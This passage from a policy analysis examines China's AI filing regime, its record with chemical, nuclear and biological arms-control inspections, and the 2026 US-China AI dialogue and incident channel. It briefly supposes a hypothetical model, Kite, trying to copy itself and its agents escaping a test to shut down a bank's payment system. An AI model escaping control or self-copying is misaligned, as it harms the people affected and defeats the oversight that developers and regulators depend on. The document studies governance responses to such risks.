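Critics can point out that the system works as officials intended. Sacks writes that the government reviews models mainly to check whether they comply with censorship requirements. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, argues that political requirements increasingly shape the design of AI systems themselves. The government's priorities support these critics. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI and put political security first, ahead of cyberattacks, according to etnet's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026).

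If the CAC added frontier risks to the same form, it might also use them to justify more censorship. Companies could respond by focusing on the questions most likely to delay a launch, which would probably still be the political ones.

Still, Sacks rejects the view that China cares only about protecting the Party, citing a CAC-linked report on frontier risks from September 2026. The report covers attacks on hospitals and energy systems, as well as catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. It recommends evaluations before deployment, followed by monitoring and verification. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee also called more broadly for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", but did not specify which risks it meant.

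Officials have extended the filing rules before, which is another reason to think they could do so again. The CAC began with recommendation algorithms, moved on to synthetic media and then to chatbots, and by autumn 2026 was filing AI services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion. It has local offices, a working procedure and penalties that companies take seriously, all of which would take years to build from nothing. Adding questions about training compute and dangerous abilities would be easy by comparison, although including internal models would require changing the 2023 measures, which exempt them.

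Lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle than the law. An official can read a chatbot's answer and decide whether it breaks a censorship rule, but needs specialists and a secure laboratory to find out whether a model can take over a server. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could supply some of both. There is therefore a fairly strong administrative case for extending the system, but weaker grounds for predicting that this will happen, because none of the published rules yet requires a dangerous-capability test before a model launches in China. The first reliable sign of a change would be a filing form with questions about how much computing power Kite's developer used and whether the model has tried to copy itself.

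## Outside checks that China has accepted: arms-control treaties and the 2026 AI channel with Washington

Foreign inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants since the late 1990s under a treaty China agreed to, so respect for sovereignty does not always keep outsiders out. Beijing may still accept inspection only on certain conditions, which nobody has yet met for AI. Its record under four arms-control regimes gives some idea of those conditions. The AI talks it began with Washington in 2026 are a newer test, because the United States is the only other country with comparable AI developers.

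Some Chinese officials deal with both arms control and AI. The head of the foreign ministry's arms control department co-chaired an AI dialogue with Britain in May 2025, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### Chemical weapons

China was a founding member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997. Governments must declare factories that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit to check the declarations. Many of these factories make ordinary products such as pesticides and dyes. China also declared former weapons plants, and by its own count has received hundreds of inspections.

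For the least sensitive factories, inspectors give five days' notice, stay no longer than 24 hours and make no more than 20 visits a year in any one country. That is a light burden for an industry as large as China's. Five days' notice of a similar visit to the data centre that trains Kite, the imagined model from Shenzhen, would give its developer time to stop a forbidden training run, but moving 20,000 chips out of the building unnoticed in that time would be hard.

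Challenge inspections go much further, because any member can demand one at short notice anywhere on another member's territory, even at an undeclared site. The accused government can't refuse, and must give the inspectors some access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. But it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the chemical analysis to checking for banned substances. Chemical inspections thus already have a rough equivalent of the privacy-preserving methods that researchers propose for AI.

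Beijing accepted challenge inspections with misgivings. When it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared that nobody should abuse these inspections or use them to compromise security interests unrelated to chemical weapons, and that it firmly opposed any abuse of verification that endangered its sovereignty. Washington had similar worries, and the American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention doesn't allow such refusals.

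The duty is the same for every member, which fits Beijing's idea of sovereign equality. But no government requested a challenge inspection, the most intrusive kind, in the convention's first quarter-century. China has let foreign inspectors into factories on a known list, but nobody knows whether it would open a military laboratory on four days' notice.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and research to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under these safeguards. It does not require this of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including China.

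China volunteered for some checks anyway. Under an agreement it signed in 1988, it gives the IAEA a list of civilian sites, and the agency chooses which to inspect. Inspectors have worked at a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi province, for example. China can take a site off the list. If it made the same offer for AI, it could let foreigners inspect a data centre that trains weather models and leave Kite's off the list.

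The IAEA designed a second agreement, the Additional Protocol, after discovering that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme. States without nuclear weapons that accept it must report much more of their nuclear activity and let inspectors visit places they have not declared as nuclear sites. China's version took effect in 2002, before any other nuclear power's. It is much narrower, though, and mainly requires China to report its nuclear trade and cooperation with states without nuclear weapons. Its stated purpose is to help the agency detect secret programmes in those states.

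This record is weaker evidence than the chemical inspections because the rules favour China. A country can also easily end voluntary disclosures. China used to report its civilian plutonium stocks to the IAEA each year, as the other nuclear powers do, but stopped after its report for 2016, without breaking any treaty.

Beijing points to the inequality between nuclear arsenals when rules would constrain its own. At a three-way meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Chinese, Russian and American presidents agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, adds that China's arsenal is far smaller than the other two, which makes three-way negotiations "neither fair nor realistic" for now. A Chinese negotiator could similarly argue that the United States has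 far more AI computing power than China and should therefore open its data centres first.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. China joined in 1984, nine years after the treaty took effect. From 1995, the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put national security and business secrets at risk.

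China has since called repeatedly for new negotiations on a binding verification protocol that would apply equally to all members, and it blames Washington for the deadlock. For a quarter of a century, Beijing has formally asked for more verification in this field than Washington would accept.

The position has required little of China, because it never had to accept a final text. China might object to particular clauses if talks resumed. The American attitude has also become less clear since September 2025, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

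Of the four regimes, this one covers the field most like AI. In both fields, a small laboratory can do dangerous work, most of the equipment has peaceful uses, and the most valuable thing an inspector could steal is knowledge. China could object to inspections of Kite on nearly the same grounds that the United States gave in 2001.

### The nuclear test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 1996 but has not ratified it. The treaty can take effect only when 44 named states, including China and the United States, have ratified it. Chinese officials say that they support the treaty and that the legislature is considering it. Beijing may be waiting for Washington, which has not ratified the treaty either. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

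Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can carry out an on-site inspection under it. China has nevertheless agreed to host 12 facilities in the worldwide monitoring network, which monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. These stations collect data continuously and send it to an international centre in Vienna. They are a useful precedent for power sensors or network taps at a data centre, although a sensor beside Kite's servers would reveal far more secrets than an earthquake detector in a remote valley.

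The negotiators argued at length over how to approve an inspection. China wanted to require a two-thirds vote, while American negotiators wanted a lower threshold. They compromised on at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 council members, or 31, vote to stop it.

The difference could decide whether China is inspected. If China came under suspicion and 20 of the chemical council's 41 members sided with it, they would fall well short of the 31 votes needed to block an inspection, and it would go ahead. If 25 of the test-ban council's 51 members sided with China, the remaining 26 would be too few to approve an inspection. A state that wants to keep inspectors out will care about this voting rule at least as much as about what inspectors may do once inside.

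China also objected to inspections based on other countries' spying. The final text lets a government support its request for an inspection with evidence from satellites and other national means, within the limits of international law. When it signed, China declared that it opposed any use of espionage to infringe its sovereignty using verification as a pretext. Negotiators on AI would probably have the same argument, because satellite images and sales records are among the main ways to find a hidden data centre.

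| Regime | What China has accepted | Its stated reason or reservation | Same duty for all states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Inspections of declared sites, and challenge inspections on demand | Nobody may abuse inspections or use them to expose unrelated secrets | Yes |
| Nuclear safeguards | Inspections at civilian sites that it offers; reports on nuclear trade | It helps the IAEA detect weapons programmes in other states | No, states without nuclear weapons must open far more |
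| Biological weapons | No inspections exist; it supports negotiating them | It blames the United States for blocking a protocol | Yes, in the protocol China wants |
| Nuclear test ban | Monitoring stations; an inspection clause that it has signed but not ratified | It opposes inspections that rest on espionage | Yes, once the treaty is in force |

China made its largest concession on outside checks in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to all members, including the United States, and lets inspected states protect unrelated secrets. An AI treaty could offer the same terms, but Beijing has not proposed one, and its new AI arrangement with Washington includes none of those terms.

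### Talks run by trade negotiators

The two governments had tried an AI dialogue once before, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania chaired for China, and officials from the State Department and the White House represented the United States. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarises China's account as reporting very limited consensus and no material outcome.

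The two sides seem to have wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to earlier climate talks, which served partly to support the wider relationship. The Americans treated the meeting more as specialised work on security risks. A government that values talks as a sign of good relations gets much of what it wants when they take place, even if they produce no rules.

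Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached when the new dialogue was being prepared. The Geneva channel ended after the change of government in Washington, mainly because of how the Americans had staffed it.

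Trump and Xi agreed to try again to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

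Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations. They held the first session that same week, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, which cites the commerce ministry. Both men are much closer to their presidents than the officials who met in Geneva were, so they can settle a dispute faster. But their departments don't test AI models, and the dialogue now depends on trade relations. The trade truce comes up for renewal in January 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI talks might stop when tension made them most useful.

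### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi visited Washington a few days later, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. According to the White House's account, reproduced in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general.

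China's version is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout. The Chinese cabinet's text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also places the next exchange "in" November instead of "by" it. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This disagreement is harmless, but the two governments would need a much more exact common vocabulary to report an accident to each other.

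Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House does not define an incident for the AI channel with China. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would trigger an alert or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

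Even a simple channel could prevent a disaster. Suppose agents built on Kite escape from a test and shut down an American bank's payment system. Washington might mistake this for an attack by Chinese military hackers. A quick message from Beijing, with technical details that help the bank stop the agents, could keep the United States from retaliating.

Washington would still have to decide whether to believe the message. It could compare Beijing's details with the traces that the agents left in the bank's systems, but it would have no right to see the test logs in Shenzhen. Beijing might not know the truth if Kite's developer had hidden the accident from its own regulator. A rule requiring developers to report such accidents would therefore make the channel more reliable, even without foreign access.

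In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest a standing arrangement that draws on the two countries' talks about military encounters at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The September agreement is narrow enough, but the published texts set a date for only one more exchange.

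The agreement followed weeks of calls in the United States for stricter control of AI, including appeals from the heads of leading labs to slow development. Asked about the new dialogue on 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said that the UN should play the central role in governance. He took no position on slowing down in the remarks reported in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent expected later talks to cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The scientists had focused on the spread of these capabilities in London that April.

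### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

On 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology.

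Such an exchange could be quite valuable. If Chinese evaluators had a better test for self-copying, American evaluators could use it on American models within weeks. But Bessent spoke of sharing practices, and as with the Shanghai Declaration, that need not include sharing results.

Xi and Trump met on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout also included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the overall relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

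Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a new position for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China catch up. He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had told NBC in Shenzhen that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reports in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

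The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA, the American government's broadcaster, found no mention of it in the written statements from the talks, so the only evidence for it is one participant's account.

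Compliance would be very hard to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do. An officer who has three seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision but has little time to judge it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. Foreign inspectors at a command post could confirm that an officer was present, but probably not that he was using his own judgment.

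The September texts include no way for either side to check the other, and officials have not described one in their statements about Shenzhen. The reported results don't include the promised exchange of testing practices either, though the two teams may still take it up in the dialogue.

### Why Beijing's AI texts leave inspections out

Chinese officials have not explained why their AI proposals contain no inspections, and there are several plausible reasons.

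The best evidence that Beijing omits AI inspections from its proposals on principle comes from the Chinese government's own documents. The 2026 white paper emphasizes sovereign equality, and China's declarations on chemical weapons and nuclear tests directly connect sovereignty with verification. Yet China made the chemical weapons declaration while agreeing to inspections. It wanted to control how inspectors behave and who can send them, and it signed after getting enough of what it wanted. The principle therefore better explains why Beijing would bargain hard over AI inspections than why it does not mention them.

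Cui Fan, a trade economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while Washington keeps its technological advantage. He had good reason to think so. In November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who would receive China's incident reports, therefore heads a department that helps decide which chips China may use.

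Chip controls also make the hardware in a data centre sensitive. An inspector would have to count the chips and note their type to find out how much computing power went into Kite. Washington would learn from the same list whether the data centre contained smuggled Nvidia chips, how well Chinese substitutes worked and which supplier to restrict next. The chemical convention lets the inspected state cover up equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, but China could not hide the chips from an inspector who had to count them.

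Because of this distrust, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a few narrow technical problems and taking up red lines or limits on releases only after the two sides have built some confidence. It also recommends keeping talks on export controls separate. This is sensible advice for a first meeting, but distrust alone can't explain the lack of inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites from 1988 because neither believed the other's declarations.

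Secrecy is a related but separate reason, since a company may want to hide its work from everyone, including friendly states. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar who wants independent safety checks, would design them with this problem in mind. Beijing's draft controls on exporting the weights of large models suggest that officials also see the weights as a national asset. But many Chinese developers publish their weights, so their remaining secrets are the training methods, the data, the hardware and perhaps a military customer. American companies mostly keep their models closed, so they have more to lose from an inspector stealing secrets.

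Washington shares this concern. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The leading country fears giving away its methods, while the other may fear revealing how far behind it is.

Difficult negotiations at the UN can't be the main reason for China's silence on checks, because the new channel with Washington needed the consent of only two governments and contains no checks either. The need for universal agreement could still explain some of the vagueness in Beijing's UN proposals, and may have prevented a strong text there. This fits the doubts about the General Assembly that Tanner and colleagues report.

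Finally, the verification tools may not be ready, as the five-year forecast by Harack and colleagues suggests. According to a commentary by China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, no formal AI treaty is likely soon, and parallel promises by the two governments would raise the same problem of checking compliance. The scientists' Venice statement is good evidence for this view, since they wanted verification but still postponed it. However, they also asked for money to develop the tools, and Beijing could have done the same without promising to admit inspectors.

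Distrust and secrecy together seem the most convincing explanation, especially for the talks with Washington. Both fit China's treaty record, since it accepted inspectors who could look for a banned substance without learning much else. Immature tools make the problem worse, because a reliable sealed counter would reveal less than a human inspector. Chinese officials have not stated these motives, so this is an inference. If Beijing still refused to discuss inspections after the United States relaxed its chip controls and engineers built a trustworthy counter, sovereignty would look like the real reason.

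### Washington's own opposition

Washington would be unlikely to accept a Chinese proposal for international inspections at present. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed the new dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The United States has also asked the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, not to govern AI.

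Trump repeated the point in Shenzhen a few hours before he met Xi. He told Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

Trump objects to rules made by many countries, which leaves some room for guardrails that he and Xi negotiate between themselves. Those could in theory include mutual checks, but Trump's refusal to "open it up" makes this unlikely, since American inspections in China would presumably require Chinese inspections in the United States.

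American opposition also makes Beijing's silence more revealing. On biological weapons, China has spent 25 years calling for verification that it knew Washington would block, which has let it present itself as the more responsible power. It could easily do the same with AI by proposing inspections that the Americans would refuse. Perhaps Chinese officials have not thought the subject through yet. They may also worry that a future American president would accept.
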